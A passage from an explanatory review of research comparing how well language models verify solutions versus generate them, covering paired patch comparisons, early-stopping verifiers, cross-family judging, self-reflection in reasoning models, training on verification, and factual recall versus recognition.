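Paired comparisons also helped with real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 reported bugs, working step by step in the code repository, and then judged them from only the bug report and the patches. The first patch fixed the bug in 26.3 percent of cases, the highest-rated patch in 28.3 percent, and the winner of the paired comparisons in 33.3 percent. The model had no access to the repository when judging, so better tools can't explain the gain.

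Singh and colleagues also divided a training budget between the two roles. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with eight attempts at solving each programming problem, and another with four attempts at solving and four at judging pairs. The second copy's single-attempt accuracy, without a verifier, was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher. The two copies had equal numbers of attempts rather than tokens, but the result suggests that training on judging can improve solving more than the same amount of additional training on solving.

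### Drawing more solutions only after a rejection

All the methods above draw a fixed number of solutions, even for easy problems. A verifier can save compute by ending the sampling early. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), the solver writes two solutions, and a verifier reasons about them together and rates each from 0 to 10. The solver writes more only if the verifier judges both wrong, and it stops once the verifier accepts a solution or the number of solutions reaches a limit of *k*.

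Suppose a solver is right on 70 percent of attempts, the verifier is perfect, and new solutions come two at a time up to a limit of eight. Both solutions in a pair are wrong 9 percent of the time, so the solver writes about 2.2 solutions on average before stopping, while voting would use all eight. Garg and colleagues measured a smaller reduction in tokens. With their trained 8-billion-parameter verifier, the procedure used between a third as many tokens as voting and the same number. It was more accurate than voting at low limits and about equally accurate at high ones. When Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions to AIME 2025, the procedure reached 77 percent accuracy with three quarters of the tokens that voting used.

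The description of the comparison doesn't make clear whether the token count includes the verifier's reasoning. This matters a lot when the solver, like the verifier, has 8 billion parameters, because a verdict could then take as much compute as a solution. It matters less with the 32-billion-parameter solver, which uses four times as many operations per token as the verifier.

The baseline may also exaggerate the saving, because the vote always used *k* solutions. A fairer test would use a vote that stops once the answers converge, as in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*. The verifier should have a real advantage over such a vote when the solver makes the same mistake twice, because the vote would stop when the answers agree, while the verifier can reject both solutions.

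This required training. At first, the model rated almost everything highly, and it gradually learned to recognize pairs in which both solutions were wrong. Its judging improved greatly, but its solving rate rose only from 77 to 78 percent on AIME 2024 and from 66 to 68 percent on AIME 2025. Garg and colleagues consider these differences in solving rate statistically insignificant.

### Different models as solver and judge

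The value of a check depends on which model wrote the solution. *Variation in Verification* tested 15 models on more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. Each model solved problems and also judged solutions from all 15 models, giving one written verdict per solution. The paper measures a problem's difficulty by how often the models solve it on average.

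The true positive rate, the share of correct solutions that judges accepted, rose steadily as problems became easier, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. This is probably because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are given. According to another model that reviewed the verdicts, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own answer in 39.1 percent of its wrongful rejections on hard problems.

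The same behavior explains scores below chance on some hard multiple-choice questions. If a judge always picks one of the two wrong options on a three-option question, it never accepts a correct answer, and it accepts a wrong answer whenever that answer matches its own, which is half the time. Its balanced accuracy is then 25 percent. The formula for a judge that solves the problem again gives this result when *q* = 0 and *m* = ½.

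The solver's strength mainly affected whether judges caught errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. Solutions by weak models contain contradictions or arithmetic slips, or are left unfinished, while those by strong models tend to make one early mistake and follow consistently from it.

This difference strongly affects what filtering can achieve. Suppose two solvers are each right 60 percent of the time, and a judge accepts 95 percent of the correct solutions from each. If the judge rejects 68 percent of the first solver's incorrect solutions, 82 percent of the solutions it accepts from that solver are correct. If it rejects 17 percent of the second solver's incorrect solutions, only 63 percent of those it accepts are correct. In the study, filtering by GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B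 and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5 on fairly easy mathematics problems.

The study also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as judges with their thinking mode on. They too accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and missed more of the errors that strong solvers made. Unlike the other judges, they also caught more errors on easier problems. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make error detection depend on whether the judge can handle the problem, but strong solvers' errors are still harder to catch.

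How well a model solved problems closely predicted how well it judged solutions on problems of medium difficulty, but less so on easier or harder ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points, or 20 after correcting for chance. On very hard problems, even the best solvers were mediocre judges. A larger judge is therefore not always worth the extra compute. When the solver was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, mainly because neither helped much.

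According to the study, pairing a weak solver with a strong judge can also save compute. For example, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to verify Qwen3-4B's solutions, compared with 483 to solve the problems itself. The 193 tokens are presumably for one verdict, because the study usually filters 64 solutions per problem, which would leave only three tokens for each. Judging all 64 solutions would then take GPT-4o about 12,400 tokens.

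A user who needs only one answer can use far fewer tokens, with the same expected accuracy, by judging solutions one at a time and stopping at the first that GPT-4o accepts. If GPT-4o accepts 70 percent of the solutions, this takes 1.4 verdicts on average, or 276 tokens at 193 tokens per verdict. The saving disappears if it accepts fewer than 40 percent, because finding an accepted solution then takes more than about 483 tokens (193/0.4) on average.

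Qwen3-4B's own tokens add to this. If its solutions are as long as GPT-4o's, it writes about 690 tokens per problem, and the two models together write twice as many tokens as GPT-4o would alone. Using both models can still save money, because a token from a small model costs far less, but it doesn't show that verifying takes fewer tokens than solving when we count the tokens from both.

### The solver's own token probabilities

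A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes, and these probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence without a verifier or extra compute. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked when a separate self-check is more useful than these probabilities.

Phalod tested five small models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Two of the measures need no extra compute. One averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer, and the other adds them up. For the self-check, the model reads its chosen answer, and Phalod records the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False" as the next token. The model writes out no reasoning when it answers or when it checks.

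The next table shows how often each signal assigns a higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| | Average log-probability | Summed log-probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.5% | 75.3% | 88.6% |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 54.7% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 59.3% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
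| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 59.0% | 65.9% | 60.8% |

The self-check outperforms the average in every row. It also outperforms the sum on science questions but does worse on misconceptions, where a model that assigns high probability to a false answer will probably also judge it correct. Whether verification seems to work on TruthfulQA therefore depends on which baseline is used, though neither requires extra compute.

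The comparison between the self-check and the sum isn't exact, because the self-check judges answers selected by the average, while the sum judges answers it selected itself. Practical results can also differ from the ranking. With its error rate held at 10 percent, Qwen2.5-7B can answer 46 percent of the science questions using the self-check, 33 percent using the sum and 1 percent using the average. On TruthfulQA, it can answer 12 percent using the sum and less than 1 percent using either of the other two.

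These signals rank answers to different questions, so part of their success may come from identifying hard questions. That helps a system decide when not to answer, but it does not help it choose among several answers to the same question. Bahuguna found that token probabilities did not help with that choice.

The self-check did worse than guessing on both sets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the only reasoning model Phalod tested. The model also answered 27.8 percent of the science questions correctly, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The test had the model score the options and its own answer without writing anything, so it could not use the long chain of thought it was trained to produce.

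## How reasoning models change the measured gap

A reasoning model often recomputes a result in its chain of thought and corrects its mistakes. A single solving attempt can therefore already include verification. If an experimenter then asks the same model whether its answer is correct, the extra check may add little, even if the model can verify answers accurately.

Suppose a model's first drafts are right half of the time on problems of equal difficulty, and its checks accept 90 percent of correct drafts and 30 percent of wrong ones. An ordinary model gives its first draft as the answer. A reasoning model keeps redrafting inside its chain of thought until its own check accepts a draft, so its answers are right 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent of the time. An experimenter then has each model judge its own answers. These numbers are invented:

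| | Solves | Chance-corrected verification score | Gap | Accuracy after the separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 50% | 60 | +10 | 75% |
| Reasoning model, new check errs independently | 75% | 60 | −15 | 90% |
| Reasoning model, new check repeats the old verdicts | 75% | 0 | −75 | 75% |

The ability to check drafts is the same in all three rows. The score in the last row is zero because every wrong answer that passed the first check also passes the second. The ordinary model with a separate check and the reasoning model without one use the same compute, an average of 1.67 drafts and 1.67 checks per problem. They differ only in whether the checks count as part of solving.

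### Verifier gain within and across model families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 21 post-trained models from four families (Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. It wrote a chain of thought in both roles, with the same sampling settings and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

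The solver and the judge have the same token limit, but their outputs may differ in length. The judge's prompt also gives more guidance, since it casts the model as a teacher and lists three things to consider, while the solver's prompt only asks for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers discarded outputs without a final answer in the required format. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens gives no answer, and this probably happens most often on hard problems, so discarding these outputs may make its solving rate look too high.

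Their main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

The gain, like the gap in *Mind the Gap*, can be positive even if a model is no better at judging solutions than at producing them. It is still more useful than a judge's plain accuracy, because a judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Verifier gain can overstate the practical benefit because it combines problems of different difficulty. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the most common way to use a check on a model's reasoning: the verifier flags suspect solutions, the model tries those problems again, and the system takes the second answer or chooses between the two. Suppose a solver is right on 80 percent of problems, and the verifier flags 10 percent of its correct solutions and half of its wrong ones. The accepted solutions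 are right 88 percent of the time, a verifier gain of about 8 points. But the solver mostly fails on hard problems, so a second attempt might succeed on only 20 percent of the flagged problems it got wrong, and on 95 percent of the flagged problems it got right. Taking the second answer whenever the verifier flags the first would then raise accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by letting 12 of the models solve problems repeatedly, up to ten times, until a verifier accepted an answer. Across all 144 pairs of solver and verifier, verifier gain correlated with the actual improvement, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This correlation shows that verifier gain ranks the pairs well, but it doesn't show that the size of the gain is accurate. The baseline is a single attempt, so the improvement also includes the benefit of using more compute.

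Models gained least from verifying their own solutions, somewhat more from verifying those of other models in their family, and most from verifying those of other families. Better solvers did not gain more from self-verification. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the gain from self-verification was minimal, consistent with QwQ-32B's gain of less than one AIME problem. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families.

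Some of this pattern could arise even if models judged their own solutions just as well as they judge others'. A judge that accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones has a gain of 26 points when the solver is right 30 percent of the time, but only 6 points when the solver is right 90 percent of the time. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong solver, whereas many of the solvers from other families are weak, including models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. *Variation in Verification* found that weak solvers' errors are also easier to spot. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to compare a model's gain on its own solutions with its gain on those of an unrelated model that solves equally many problems.

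Reasoning post-training has a similar effect on the comparison. It raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 percent for Qwen3. In both families, the post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than the base models did and gained less from self-verification, but they gained more from judging other families' answers. Verifier gain can't exceed the share of solutions that are wrong. If the 35.4 percent is in percentage points, the largest possible gain from self-verification fell by about 35 points for Qwen3, regardless of any change in how well it judges.

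These results seem to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that one form of the gap grows with a model's pretraining compute. But they tested base models, and the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families in the newer study still gained something from judging themselves.

### Unprompted checks while solving

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me verify" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 solutions and 73 percent of the DeepSeek ones, compared with only 1 to 2 percent of those by Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

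The search detects words associated with checking rather than the checks themselves, so a single "wait" counts as much as a complete recalculation. It can also match by accident, since one of its phrases, "i made", occurs in "Levi made 12 muffins". Such matches must be rare, or Llama3 and Qwen2.5 would have scored higher than 1 to 2 percent. Missed checks could be more common, because a model can substitute its answer back into an equation without using any of the phrases. The percentages are good evidence that the two newer families write differently, but weaker evidence of how much they verify.

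In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what such checks achieve. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which are also in the study of verifier gain. Another language model marked every place in the chain of thought where the solver had reached a possible final answer. In a sample of 100 solutions, people agreed with 94 percent of these marks. The paper counts everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

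Over 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The effect on accuracy is more informative than these rates, because most of a good solver's answers are right and it should often confirm them. Reflection used between 16.8 and 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percent. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also describes confirmatory reflection in a small DeepSeek model, which went on to endorse its earlier steps after giving the correct answer.

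In the invented example, internal checking raised accuracy by 25 points, far more than Kang and colleagues found. Their results therefore suggest a different reason for the small gains from self-verification. The models may confirm a wrong answer while solving and again when judging, rather than having already corrected most of the errors they could recognize. However, the study counts only checks that follow a complete answer. Correcting an intermediate step before the first answer is also verification, but it counts toward the accuracy of that answer.

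The figures for Qwen2.5 also fit poorly with the idea that the models have already done the checking. Post-training reduced these models' gain from self-verification, yet the post-trained models used the checking phrases in only 1 to 2 percent of their solutions. Unless the search missed most of their checks, the reduction must have another cause, perhaps that the models got better at solving.

A more direct test would stop a reasoning model at its first complete answer and use the remaining tokens for a separate judging call. If this matched the accuracy of an uninterrupted attempt, the separate check would be as effective as the model's internal checking. Kang and colleagues instead ended the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared, which saved 24.5 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 percent. A comparison at equal compute could use the saved tokens for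 about a third more attempts and include them in a vote.

### Judges that accept solutions like their own

Lu and colleagues' second explanation is that judges favor solutions resembling their own. They used a small language model to turn each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measured the average similarity between two models' solutions. Judges accepted wrong solutions more often when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. When the solver and judge came from different model families, verifier gain also fell clearly as similarity rose.

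A second measure of similarity is the probability that the judge assigns to the solver's text. Some texts are predictable for every model, so each solver's average was first subtracted. With this measure, judges again accepted more wrong solutions from similar solvers. Verifier gain again fell as similarity increased across families, but within families it rose very slightly.

This explanation doesn't require the solver to have checked anything, so it could account for the decline in Qwen2.5's gain. But a judge could accept similar solutions for at least two reasons. It may be biased toward a familiar style, or it may make the same mistakes as the solver and so reach the same wrong answers. Rewriting a wrong solution in another model's style could distinguish between these reasons. A judge biased toward familiar wording would accept the rewritten solution less often, while one that makes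 the same mistake would still accept it. Strong models' solutions may also resemble one another because most of them are correct, which leaves little room for a gain.

The best choice of verifier depends on which explanation is right. If reasoning models have already removed most of the errors that any judge could recognize, even an unrelated judge will add little to their solutions. If judges add little because they resemble the solver, an unrelated judge should help. The averages for each judge can't distinguish these explanations because they combine solvers that check themselves with solvers that don't. The relevant comparison is how much DeepSeek judges help Qwen3 solvers, and how much Qwen3 judges help DeepSeek solvers, among models that solve about the same number of problems.

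### Tasks on which a separate check helps more

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, gains also depended on the task. They were larger on Sudoku, the two sets of mathematics problems, and 3SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. They were smaller on questions about science, social science and common sense, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as a solver.

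Lu and colleagues relate the gains on Sudoku and 3SAT to the difference between exponential search and quick checking. But their puzzles were small. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells, so filling them may take less work than checking all 27 rows, columns and boxes. The 3SAT problems had at most eight variables, so there were at most 256 combinations to try. The gains may have more to do with how the answers can be checked. A completed grid, like a Hamiltonian cycle, contains everything needed to check it, so the judge doesn't have to repeat the solver's reasoning or its mistakes.

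The study found smaller gains on multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices than on the puzzles. A judge who recomputes the product does the same 64 multiplications as the solver. A faster method multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results, but at this size it still takes up to 48 multiplications and can miss an error.

None of the nine benchmarks requires a proof, and when the task is to write proofs, developers still build separate checks around reasoning models. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang run Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 through a cycle of verification and revision on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics research system in which a verifier checks a reasoning model's proposed solutions for flaws and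 the system then revises them. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which its developers say made researchers more efficient.

These systems' results fit the earlier finding in *Hard2Verify* that strong reasoning models judged whole proofs much better than they produced them. Repeated revision also gives the solver more compute, so a gold-medal result alone doesn't show how much the separate verifier contributed.

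### Training on verification alone

If solving includes checking, practice at checking should improve solving. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One copy of each model earned a reward for correct answers. The other also wrote answers, but earned a reward only for correctly judging whether its answers were right. Its training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers and left out problems it had failed on every attempt.

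The next table shows average solving accuracy and length on six sets of mathematics problems, and how often each model correctly judged solutions by a DeepSeek model:

| Model | Trained to | Solves | Tokens per solution | Judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
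| | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

The solving rates are similar, but at 7 billion parameters the model trained to judge used only about a quarter of the tokens. With an equal token budget, it could write nearly four solutions for every one by the model trained to solve, and choose an answer by vote. However, it did worse on AIME 2025, solving 11.7 percent of the problems compared with 18.1 percent for the model trained to solve.

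The benefit for solving is modest in absolute terms. When answers were chosen by a vote over 32 solutions, the smallest model solved 52.2 percent of the problems in one collection before training, 54.2 percent after training to solve and 55.2 percent after training to judge. Both training runs had the same number of steps, but in each step of training to judge, the model wrote 1,024 answers before its verdicts, so training to judge used about twice as many samples. It may still have used fewer tokens if its samples were much shorter.

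Chen and colleagues report an asymmetry in which learning to solve doesn't improve judging, but it appears in the last column only for the two smaller models. Training to solve changed their judging accuracy by +0.4 and −4.6 points, while training to judge raised it by 16.7 and 5.9. For the largest model, the two kinds of training raised judging accuracy by similar amounts, 4.4 and 5.0 points. The asymmetry may weaken as models get larger, but the study included no model above 7 billion parameters.

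To see whether the models applied their training when solving, the researchers gave them partial solutions to 1,545 problems, into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The model trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to solve. This is better evidence of checking during solving than a search for phrases that suggest checking, because the model can succeed only by overcoming the inserted mistake.

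Training on judging also made a separate check more useful. The researchers combined the smallest model's verdicts on its own solutions with a vote. For the untrained model and the one trained to solve, this lowered accuracy or barely changed it on all four sets of problems. For the model trained to judge, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of them. The largest gain amounts to a single AIME problem, and the comparison doesn't count the tokens in the verdicts. Still, the gains suggest that separate checks can remain useful even when a model checks its work better while solving.

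Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best on average, with solving rates of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 percent for the three sizes. An experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests why checking might help a solver even if it rarely corrects a finished answer. They trained two ordinary models on correct solutions that either stopped at the first answer or continued through as many as six, with the same total number of training tokens. Training on the longer solutions improved accuracy by 4.05 percentage points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections.

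### Factual recall with more reasoning effort

More reasoning can improve answers on most of the tasks discussed so far. Davidson and colleagues tested whether it also helps with isolated facts. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, the model also judged the true value and a false one. They ran every model at low and medium reasoning effort, using the same setting for answering and judging.

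They report balanced accuracy for verification, averaged over the three kinds of facts. The last two columns are arithmetic from their rounded figures:

| Model | Effort | Generates | Verifies | Chance-corrected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 45% | 73% | 46 | +1 |
| | Medium | 45% | 75% | 50 | +5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low | 30% | 63% | 26 | −4 |
| | Medium | 31% | 67% | 34 | +3 |
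| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 65% | 83% | 66 | +1 |
| | Medium | 64% | 84% | 68 | +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 62% | 82% | 64 | +2 |
| | Medium | 62% | 84% | 68 | +6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Low | 35% | 67% | 34 | −1 |
| | Medium | 35% | 63% | 26 | −9 |

More reasoning effort left generation scores almost unchanged in every model. At low effort, GPT-5.4 seems to verify 28 points better than it generates, but the gap nearly disappears after correcting for chance. The corrected gap is slightly larger at medium effort in four of the five models, so more reasoning did not close it. But the correction doubles any error in the verification figures, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Equal effort settings also don't guarantee equal token counts, and the test didn't include high effort.

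Reasoning effort changed how readily the OpenAI models agreed with a statement. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 71 percent of true statements at low effort and 91 percent at medium, but it also accepted more of the false ones, 57 percent instead of 46. An experimenter who tested only true statements would have mistaken much of this greater willingness to agree for better verification.

Some facts also have a gap that doesn't show in the average. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low effort gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of incorrect ones, for a chance-corrected score of 68. The gap is +18, with a 95 percent interval of about +8 to +28 if the errors in the three rates are independent. Davidson and colleagues chose this period as an illustration, so it probably isn't typical.

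According to this account, a model that has seen too little about a fact can neither state nor recognize it. With more exposure it can recognize the fact but not state it, and with still more it can do both. Gaps should therefore be largest on facts with moderate coverage. On well-covered facts, the correction can make the gap negative. A model that states 95 percent of them correctly and verifies with 95 percent balanced accuracy has a corrected score of 90 and a gap of −5. These negative gaps could cancel positive ones in an average.

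The same order appeared in controlled training. Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones fell sharply, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. The models wrote out reasoning both when producing facts and when judging them, so the gap in this experiment depended on training and not on whether the judge could reason.

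### Why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

A model computes its chain of thought from the question, its parameters and the random choices made in sampling. If none of these contains information about a basketball score, reasoning can't add any. The question about Tina's party gives enough information to work out how many sodas were left, but a question about a particular game doesn't imply that it ended 104 to 96. Reasoning could help a model recover a fact that it stores but can't easily retrieve, or combine several facts it knows, but the flat generation rates suggest that neither happened often here.

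Verification can succeed with less information than generation because the verifier is given a candidate answer. Suppose a model remembers that the winner of a game scored 104, but only that the loser scored in the 90s. It has a one in ten chance of stating the right score. When judging a proposed score, it can accept every correct one and reject any with the wrong total for the winner or a total outside the 90s for the loser. This gap comes from partial memory, and more inference compute in either role would not change it.

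Partial memory also explains why the choice of false candidates matters. In a separate test, Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain position in the American music charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting the song that had held that position a week earlier or later than another random song from the top ten. The neighboring week's song presumably fits better with the model's partial memory.

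This may help explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap closed because the models had seen those facts often enough, but a model that answers only 41.5 percent of the questions correctly can't have learned the facts very well. Another possible explanation is that Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model that remembers only that the winner scored 104 might guess 104 to 93. It would then accept that wrong answer when judging, because the answer agrees with everything it remembers, although it could reject many false scores chosen by someone else.
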